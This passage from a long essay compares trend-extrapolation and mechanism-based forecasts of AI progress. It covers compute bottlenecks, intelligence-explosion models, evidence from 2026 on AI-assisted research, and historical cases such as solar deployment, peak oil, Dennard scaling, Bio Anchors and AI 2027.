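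Still, Gundlach's result gives forecasters some basis for estimating when an otherwise vague limit will take effect. If most algorithmic gains need more compute, slower growth in the supply of chips or power will slow algorithmic progress too, at about the same time and with the same warning signs. Many forecasts, including the AI 2027 scenario, instead assume that algorithmic efficiency grows smoothly whatever happens to compute.

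### The claim that AI needs a new paradigm

Some critics think that no amount of compute will produce human-level AI without an idea that today's methods lack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from large language models. A good argument for his view is that people rarely write down what every reader knows, such as what happens to a cup when someone pushes it off a table. A model can learn much of this indirectly, but an agent that has to plan in unfamiliar surroundings must predict the results of actions that nobody has described. LeCun therefore favours systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and plan with what they have learned.

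The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AGI will combine deep learning with something else, and has long argued for explicit symbols and rules. A program that adds by rule works for numbers of any length, whereas a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers longer than those it has seen. More examples let the network handle longer numbers, but it still fails beyond some length. If reasoning in general works like addition, larger models will keep failing on problems unlike their training data.

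Both arguments identify a missing input and give a reason compute can't replace it, so they pass two of the five tests for a specified bottleneck. Neither gives a date, and it is unclear how much models can improve without the missing idea.

In his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants that AGI may need a new paradigm and asks how large it would have to be. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun's objection applies only as far back as the transformer of 2017. Marcus's might apply as far back as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. Alexander then applies Lindy's law to the time since the last step of each size. The first two columns of dates below are his, and the last follows from the same formula.

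| Size of the missing step | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that AGI is too distant to worry about, since a 25% chance within three to five years is high for something so important. But the same table gives even odds of waiting until 2035 or 2042, well after the dates implied by extending METR's trend. Alexander calls Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait because the number of researchers is growing so fast. His own list of discoveries gives less support for a short wait, since it has nothing between 1967 and 2010. But it also includes two advances since 2017, the training methods behind chatbots and those behind reasoning models, and someone who counts these as paradigms would expect another soon. The history is too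 short to settle how often large steps come, and people who disagree about what counts as large will estimate different rates.

Alexander also doubts that a wall would delay progress for long. Companies have no reason to pursue new paradigms while language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. Gundlach's findings suggest that a few months is optimistic. An innovation that helps mainly at scale shows only modest gains in a small trial, so a company might need a large training run to test each candidate before it found the right one.

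A critic could give the claim a test date by naming a task and an amount of compute. For example, the critic might predict that language models will still be unable to design useful AI evaluations for METR with 100 times the training compute of today's largest run. If training compute grows 5× a year, developers will reach that amount in 2.9 years, so the prediction could be tested in the second half of 2029. The critic would also have to define in advance which changes count as a new paradigm. Today's agents write and run ordinary programs, and without a definition, Marcus's opponents could call this a refutation of his view while he called it the hybrid he had asked for. An early sign that the critic was right would be a task on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, even as their scores on other tasks rise.

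### Forecasting an acceleration also needs a mechanism

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and make progress much faster. This is as much a departure from the trend as a plateau is. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't predict it, and neither does the fact that AI has become good at programming. Economists model the mechanism with a research production function, which relates the rate of discovery to what goes into research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

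improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. F combines compute and labour into one measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

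Diminishing returns of this kind are normal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Nicholas Bloom and others which found that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth took ever more research effort. With AI the effort may grow by itself, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The outcome then depends on the return to research, r, defined so that doubling all research done to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose that AI does all the research, that compute never limits it, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Later doublings take this long:

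| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

In the last row, the times add up to less than 21 months however many doublings follow, so efficiency would become infinite by then if nothing else intervened. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. In the first row, progress keeps slowing even with full automation. Because automation is compatible with every row, a forecaster needs to predict more than that AI will automate research.

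Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many of them assume too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, which makes them too low, but also count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, which makes them too high. After weighing both errors, he considered an explosion less likely than he had before, but still possible.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The table assumed that compute for experiments never runs short. Suppose instead that every idea needs one test run and a company has enough compute for 100 runs a month. With ten times as many researchers, it would have ten times as many ideas but could still test only 100 a month. At the other extreme, a researcher might be able to work out in a month of careful thought exactly what a run would have shown. A company with 100 researchers and 100 runs would then get 200 results a month, and one with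 1,000 researchers and the same number of runs would get 1,100.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to place real cases between these extremes. It is 0 when adding more of one input does nothing without more of the other, and it rises as the inputs become easier to exchange. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. If labour and compute start with equal weight and compute stays fixed, total research effort grows as follows.

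| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 30× |
| 2.58 | About 300× |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, the companies moved heavily towards compute, as they would if it could easily replace researchers. The estimate was 2.58, which means that a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute raises compute per researcher about 380-fold.

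Their alternative model gave the opposite result. It reflects the possibility that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models, which kept growing. Near-frontier experiments, unlike raw compute, became more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies kept buying them, which led to an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The first estimate implies that AI researchers could speed up progress enormously with the chips they have, while the second implies that they would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

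The data can't show which is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade, because their method treats the number of possible frontier experiments as constant.

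People who expect an explosion can reply that AI systems skilled at research would learn more from small experiments than people do. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size run would use. Whitfill and Wu allow for learning from small experiments, but they assume that AI is no better at it than people are. Developers' experience provides evidence against the reply. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

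Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates inconclusive and propose improving on them with an inexpensive survey. It would ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave most of the benefit of doubling both, the compute bottleneck would look weak.

Human labour could also become a bottleneck. Suppose people still have to do a fifth of the work, and AI makes the other four fifths instantaneous. Research then becomes at most five times as fast, however many AI systems a company runs. It speeds up further only if AI learns to do some of the remaining fifth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the effects of both cheaper AI labour and a shrinking share of tasks that only people can do. It leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so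 its conditions for an intelligence explosion apply only where compute is not the constraint.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if human labour and compute stop growing. It multiplies three quantities around the loop from algorithms to capabilities and back:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

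They set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch's index, so the condition holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%.

A rough check compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Even this figure, which is probably inflated, is below the threshold.

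The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Keeping their other figures and changing only that one gives:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.4 | 36% |
| 3× | 1 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

AI research would already have passed the threshold under Ho's guess of 10×, but would be far from it under Gundlach's 1.6×. Growth in the index gives some reason to prefer the upper rows. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, 5× more compute and 10× better algorithms would add 25 points a year, but the top score has been rising by about 14. The check is crude because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate. It also assumes that each additional point adds the same percentage to research productivity. Cunningham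 and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, so a result below the threshold in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

Developers are using AI more in their research. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

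None of these figures measures the pace of progress. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's researchers found more direct evidence at Anthropic, where the pace had doubled. But a single doubling does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table of doubling times, the pace would also double if a company suddenly gained a large AI workforce, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. Naam also found that time horizons inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's chart would predict, which is a further reason for caution.

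Experiments with AI agents show how such a slowdown could begin. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. In a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found cheap improvements at first, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, and a better agent or a different task could give another result.

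Gains can also run out because AI improves only part of the process. If training consists of two steps that use equal compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, efficiency doubles and then stops rising until someone improves the other. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results a program can check, such as making code run faster. Skill at these tasks might be enough to keep algorithms improving without making models better at work that calls for judgement. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that general problem-solving ability has to come from slow and expensive contact with real problems, which a data centre can't supply. If that is right, AI research could accelerate while bringing little improvement on METR's less checkable tasks and little benefit to much of the economy.

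Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The best sign of such an acceleration would be a series of models from the same developer, each speeding up research by a larger percentage than the last, while research compute and staff grow no faster than before.

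## How trend and mechanism forecasts have performed

Someone who knows what drives a trend should be able to forecast it better than someone who only extends the line. Forecasters in energy, computing and aviation have used both methods for decades, and their results give some idea of how often the extra knowledge helps.

### Solar power

For years, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would keep adding solar panels at about the current rate. Whenever actual installations came in higher, the agency raised its starting point and again projected nearly flat additions (*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*). The 2015 edition projected that annual additions would stay below their 2013 level of about 38 gigawatts until at least 2035, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The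 2018 edition projected that they would fall to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018)). The world installed around 600 gigawatts in 2024.

The IEA's flat projections for solar power were based on a mechanism. The agency calls its projections scenarios, not forecasts, and the main one counted only policies that governments had adopted or announced. Solar power was expensive and depended on subsidies, so there was little reason to project growth in a scenario with few new subsidies. But installing panels also made them cheaper, which attracted buyers who needed less subsidy or none. The IEA had correctly identified subsidies as a driver but underestimated this feedback loop.

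Commercial forecasters did only somewhat better. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to reach no more than 120–125 gigawatts through 2024. Installations reached about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during the pandemic. The errors were specific to fast-growing technologies. A study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine describes, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those of solar growth were far too low.

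Extending the exponential didn't work well either. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. If that continued, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this as a point of comparison and warned that it came without good error estimates. Rough figures for the first 11 years look like this:

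| Assumption from 2013 | Growth in solar power by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Additions stay at the 2013 level | 4× |
| Growth continues at 42.5% a year | 49× |
| What happened | About 15× |

The IEA's flat forecast for solar deployment was too low by a factor of nearly four, and an exponential forecast at the old growth rate was too high by a factor of more than three. Growth remained exponential, so the IEA's critics were right about the shape of the curve, but it slowed to about 28% a year. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* incorrectly says that deployment grew at the same rate every year.

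The IEA has since raised its renewables forecast, which grew by 76% between the 2020 and 2022 reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The 2025 *Outlook* forecasts that solar additions will average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035 (TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). That is about what the world installed in 2024, so the IEA is again predicting a plateau, at six times the 2018 edition's figure for 2035. It may be right this time, since additions will level off eventually, but its earlier misses don't show when that will happen.

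*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared its own cost forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models used in climate policy. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had higher costs than its median forecast, and several had less capacity in 2040 than already operates today. According to the paper, the likely reason is outdated input data rather than a different view of how costs behave. For wind, only 38% of the scenarios had higher costs than its median forecast.

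### Peak oil

Oil is a better case for the sceptic than solar because it is a finite stock. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that oil output would follow a bell-shaped curve whose area equalled all the oil that could ever be recovered. If the United States had 150 billion recoverable barrels, output would peak around 1965, and if it had 200 billion, around 1970. The extra third delayed the peak by only five years because consumption was growing so fast. American output did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to 5 million by 2008.

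U.S. oil output grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 1956. Extrapolating that trend would have given a forecast of some 60 million barrels a day by 2008, which was far too high. For half a century, Hubbert's mechanism gave a far better forecast than the trend alone.

Then companies learned to produce oil from shale at a reasonable cost by fracturing the rock. American output passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's world forecast had failed earlier. He expected production to peak around 2000 at roughly half that year's actual output, and production has risen since.

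The geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that production of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, would start to decline before 2010. They may have been right, since in 2010 the International Energy Agency put the peak of conventional crude in 2006. But people who heard "peak oil" expected fuel shortages, and total production kept growing because of shale, tar sands and other sources that the forecast had left out.

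Part of the reason is that a shortage changes incentives. The price of oil rose from around $30 a barrel in 2000 to over $140 for a time in 2008, which made it worth paying for methods that had been too expensive. Forecasters who treat the stock as fixed miss this, and those who predicted that AI developers would run out of text by 2026 made a similar mistake. However, substitutes do not always arrive in time. Nearly forty years passed between the peak in American oil production and the recovery.

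### Clock speeds and airspeed

Some trends did stop for physical reasons that engineers understood beforehand. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor s and its voltage shrinks by the same factor. The power a transistor uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching speed

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of s, its capacitance falls by s, its voltage squared falls by s², and its switching speed can rise by s. Power per transistor therefore falls by s². The transistor's area also falls by s², so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before while running faster. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it let them raise clock speeds with each generation of chips.

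Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage, which can't continue indefinitely. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and at room temperature the leak grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Dennard's paper already noted that this leakage behaviour did not scale. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, if the trend continued, chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010.

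The trend broke at about the predicted time. The clock speeds of Intel's processors had risen from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have passed 4,000 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest desktop chips run at about 6. This is probably the best example of a specified bottleneck that held. The warning specified the input, its limit and a date, and nobody found a way to keep raising clock speeds at that pace. Computers went on improving because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip and used them to do many calculations in parallel. The graphics chips that now train AI models are a product of that change.

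*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four technologies, such as propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limit. The record rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, doubling every 12 years. Had that pace continued, the record would now exceed 100,000 km/h, well above the speed needed to leave the earth. Instead, the official jet record has stood at about 3,530 km/h since 1976.

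Heat explains much of this. A plane heats the air it brings to a halt in front of it, and the temperature rise grows with the square of the plane's speed. At the record speed the air reaches a little over 400°C, too hot for aluminium, and at twice that speed it reaches over 1,500°C. Rocket planes flew at more than 7,000 km/h in the 1960s, so going faster was possible, but it was very expensive and hardly anyone had a use for it. Scott Alexander thinks a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. Perhaps they could have, but in the 1960s several governments were paying for supersonic airliners because they believed passengers would soon fly in them routinely.

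### Tests on dozens of technologies

Well-known cases like these are a poor sample because people usually remember them for somebody being badly wrong. A few studies instead apply the same forecasting methods to every technology the researchers could find data for. They use hindcasting, in which a researcher picks a past date, forecasts using only the data available then, and compares the forecast with what happened.

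Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for the unit cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Moore's law uses only the date, and Wright's law uses cumulative production. Another formula uses annual production, on the theory that large factories are cheaper per unit. Two others combine these variables, and the last is Wright's law with a one-year delay.

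Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. This ranking supports mechanisms less than it appears to, because the test of Wright's law used actual production in the forecast year, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Even with this information, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same small advantage for Wright's law. It also found that when one of the two laws predicts too much progress, the other nearly always does too.

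The formula with the most detailed account of causes made the worst forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus combined Moore's and Wright's laws so that cost could fall both with learning from production and with time. His formula fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Production and time had risen together, so it was impossible to tell from the data how much of the fall in cost came from each. A small error in that split made the forecast much worse without affecting the fit.

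That is an argument against estimating causes from the same short series one is trying to extend, not against knowing them. Sourbut's exponent and others like it therefore need evidence from outside the trend.

Farmer and Lafond asked how far a bare trend can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. Their forecast was simply the average of the last few yearly changes, continued. If a forecaster uses m past changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

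τ + τ²/m

Forecast error comes from future shocks and from small errors in the estimated slope, which matter more the further ahead one looks. When the slope is estimated from five past changes, the typical error after 20 years is about nine times as large as after one year.

They then made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies at horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. After correcting for this, they found that the spread of errors matched the theory well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted. Individual technologies did break from their trends, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting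 useless.

Their forecast for solar modules started from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, which had been falling by about 10% a year. The median forecast for 2023 was $0.30, with a 95% range from about $0.07 to $1.25, a factor of 17. By late 2023 modules cost less than $0.20, which was within the range. Most people who quote a trend give only the median and leave out the range.

Experts have mostly done worse than simple trend models. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies, gathered through structured interviews and surveys, with forecasts from four simple models based on time or production. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies.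 Experts can take account of a new factory or laboratory result that isn't in the trend data, but this evidently didn't make up for their overly narrow ranges. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report that earlier reviews found the same overconfidence.

Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector at once. If so, the five errors largely share a cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the comparison covered at most ten years, and the researchers don't think it proves that models are better in general. Wind experts were similarly surprised. By 2020 they expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than they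 had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Forecasters expected solar power to stop getting cheaper and nuclear power to stop getting more expensive, but both trends lasted longer than they expected.

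### METR's trend after its first year

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a time horizon of about an hour. Continuing the trend from there implied a little over three hours by February 2026, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly four times the forecast.

The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its set of tasks in between and later corrected its method. Since 2024, time horizons had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. Over a year, that difference amounts to a factor of about 1.6. Even after adjusting for it, the trend forecast would still be too low by more than a factor of two.

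The line's forecast was too low mainly because it left out an acceleration that had already begun. METR's original paper mentioned that horizons had been growing faster since 2024, doubling roughly every four months. Extending that faster trend would have given a forecast of about seven hours, which is still too low but much closer. The sceptical forecasts were also too low, including the plateau of four to seven hours implied by the curve Ge and colleagues fitted.

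A miss of this size seems ordinary by the standards of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. They found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and that the typical yearly shock is about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement (both in logarithms). If that held for time horizons, a one-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, and one forecast in six or seven would miss by as much as METR's did. Applying the rule here is a stretch, since time horizons aren't costs and have grown faster than anything in their data. But it suggests that an error bar of a few months is far too small for a date several years away.

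In early 2025 it was publicly known that developers were spending much more on reinforcement learning and had started from a small base. Someone could have used that mechanism to predict faster growth in time horizons. But the explanation in *METR Time Horizons* came only after horizons had started growing faster, and it's easier to find the cause of a change than to say in advance which of many new developments will matter.

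### Bio Anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from its causes is the Biological Anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its method has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that can do what people do, if developers used the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra averaged several guesses, or anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain and another from all the computation in the brains of our ancestors over the whole of evolution.
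2. Forecast how fast developers' spending will grow and computing power will get cheaper.
3. Forecast how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which the supply meets the requirement.

The median forecast from Cotra's Bio Anchors model was about 2053. In 2026, most people who work on such forecasts thought that was much too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* investigates why, relying on John Crox's 2025 report card for Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which shares most of Cotra's assumptions. Both versions were about right on spending and chip prices, which was impressive in 2020. But their forecast for growth in algorithmic efficiency was 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%. Because algorithms improved faster than forecast, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

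How much does one wrong number matter? By Alexander's account the model has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant growth the time this takes is easy to work out:

| Growth in effective compute per year | What it assumes | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | The original figures | 22 |
| 8.3× | Algorithms corrected to 3× a year | 13 |
| 10.7× | Growth in computing power corrected as well | 12 |

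Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes about nine of the ten years. The real model gave a later date than this table suggests because its spending growth tapers off. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

Cotra took her figure mainly from a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress, because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities she cared about. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time, but mentioned it only in passing while criticizing her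 reliance on Moore's law.

One wrong parameter threw the forecast off so far because the model treated it as known. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic improvement and the price of computing power where she needed ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical. A range of 30% to 200% a year would have been hard to rule out in 2020, and using it would have spread the forecast over decades.

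A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a possible second flaw, which *Open Thread 422* passed on. To get from the brain to a machine, Cotra guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Hardly any of these comparisons depend on the state of AI, so they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet by her own figure of 30% a year, algorithms improve almost 200-fold in twenty years, so the answer can't be right for all three dates, and it's unclear why it should be right for 2020.

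It is too early to be sure of Alexander's conclusion that the approach was sound and one number was off. He judges the corrected date of 2030 by how well it matches what informed people now expect, and both could be wrong. The correction is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Using Gundlach's estimate of 1.6× a year instead of 3× would change the last row of the table from 12 years to 16.

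Still, the report had an advantage over a bare date based on a general impression. Cotra had written down each part of the forecast separately, so five years later Crox could check the parts one at a time and find the one that had failed.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The forecasting group now called the AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It came with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers, and the model's most likely dates were around 2027 and 2028. One version of the model started from METR's time horizons but gave a large weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

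The blogger titotal attacked this curve in a long critique in June 2025. The doubling times form a series that adds up to a finite total:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, horizons become infinite within 45 months, whatever their starting length. For a target horizon of one working month (167 hours), the table compares a start at 15 minutes, roughly the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a start at 15 seconds.

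| Starting horizon | Ordinary exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

Under the faster curve, an AI model sixty times worse reaches the goal only eight months later. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the curve's shape and little on the current state of AI. Titotal argued that the forecasters had not supported that shape with good theoretical reasons or evidence from past horizons, and also found mistakes in how they had implemented and presented their forecasting model.

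Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended faster-than-exponential growth. His main argument is that an AI as capable as a person should manage tasks of any length that people can manage, meaning its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. He also thinks that moving from one-month to two-month projects requires fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day projects.

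This is an argument from mechanism, and the declining hazard rates Hamilton found in METR's data partly fit it. But the argument doesn't establish when the speed-up starts, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 2%. At 2%, the total time would be 50T, or almost 19 years.

Data from the next year could not show which curve was right. From a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 5.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the faster curve gives 6.8 hours. METR's margin of error is far wider than the difference between them, and both are below the 12 hours it measured.

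The forecasters replaced the model in December 2025. In the new model, AI takes over all programming work at least three years later than in the old one, mainly because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Early in 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were about right, but the measurable quantities had moved at only about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had coding agents solving 85% of the problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best agents solved about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for March 2027 would happen around March 2028.

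AI 2027 therefore overestimated the pace of progress on its own measures in a year when METR's plain trend underestimated it. The criticism is softened by the fact that the scenario was more aggressive than its writers' median expectations, and a one-year error in forecasting such fast progress is smaller than the errors many of their critics made. But the model's extra mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, was the part they had to revise most, and it remains the hardest to measure.

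### What experts expected in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament with a group of superforecasters and a group of experts in fields such as AI and biology. The superforecasters had earned that name with accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics. Three years later, the institute checked the questions that had been resolved.

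The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Models also did better than expected on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The experts had given a 21% chance of results at least that good, and the superforecasters 9%.

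Superforecasters are trained to start from how often similar events have happened and adjust from there. This works well for elections and wars, but with AI it may have led them to focus on how rarely machines had reached such milestones instead of how fast they were approaching them. The experts knew more about the causes and made better forecasts, though still not good ones.

These results are weaker evidence of a general bias than they look. The AI questions all depended on the same few advances, so several wrong forecasts are not much stronger evidence than one. The same people were too optimistic about other technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable power and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Adjusting every forecast upward on the assumption that experts always underestimate technology would have made those errors larger.

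### The trends that people forget

All of these comparisons depend on which trends they include. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also lists the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly forecast that the decline would level off. Because the list includes only premature forecasts of leveling off, it can't show how often such forecasts are premature.

Examples of trends extrapolated too far are just as easy to find. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about a thousand nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Nuclear power had grown quickly until then, as solar power did later. Someone comparing the two in their early years would have had trouble telling which trend to trust without looking at how construction costs were changing.

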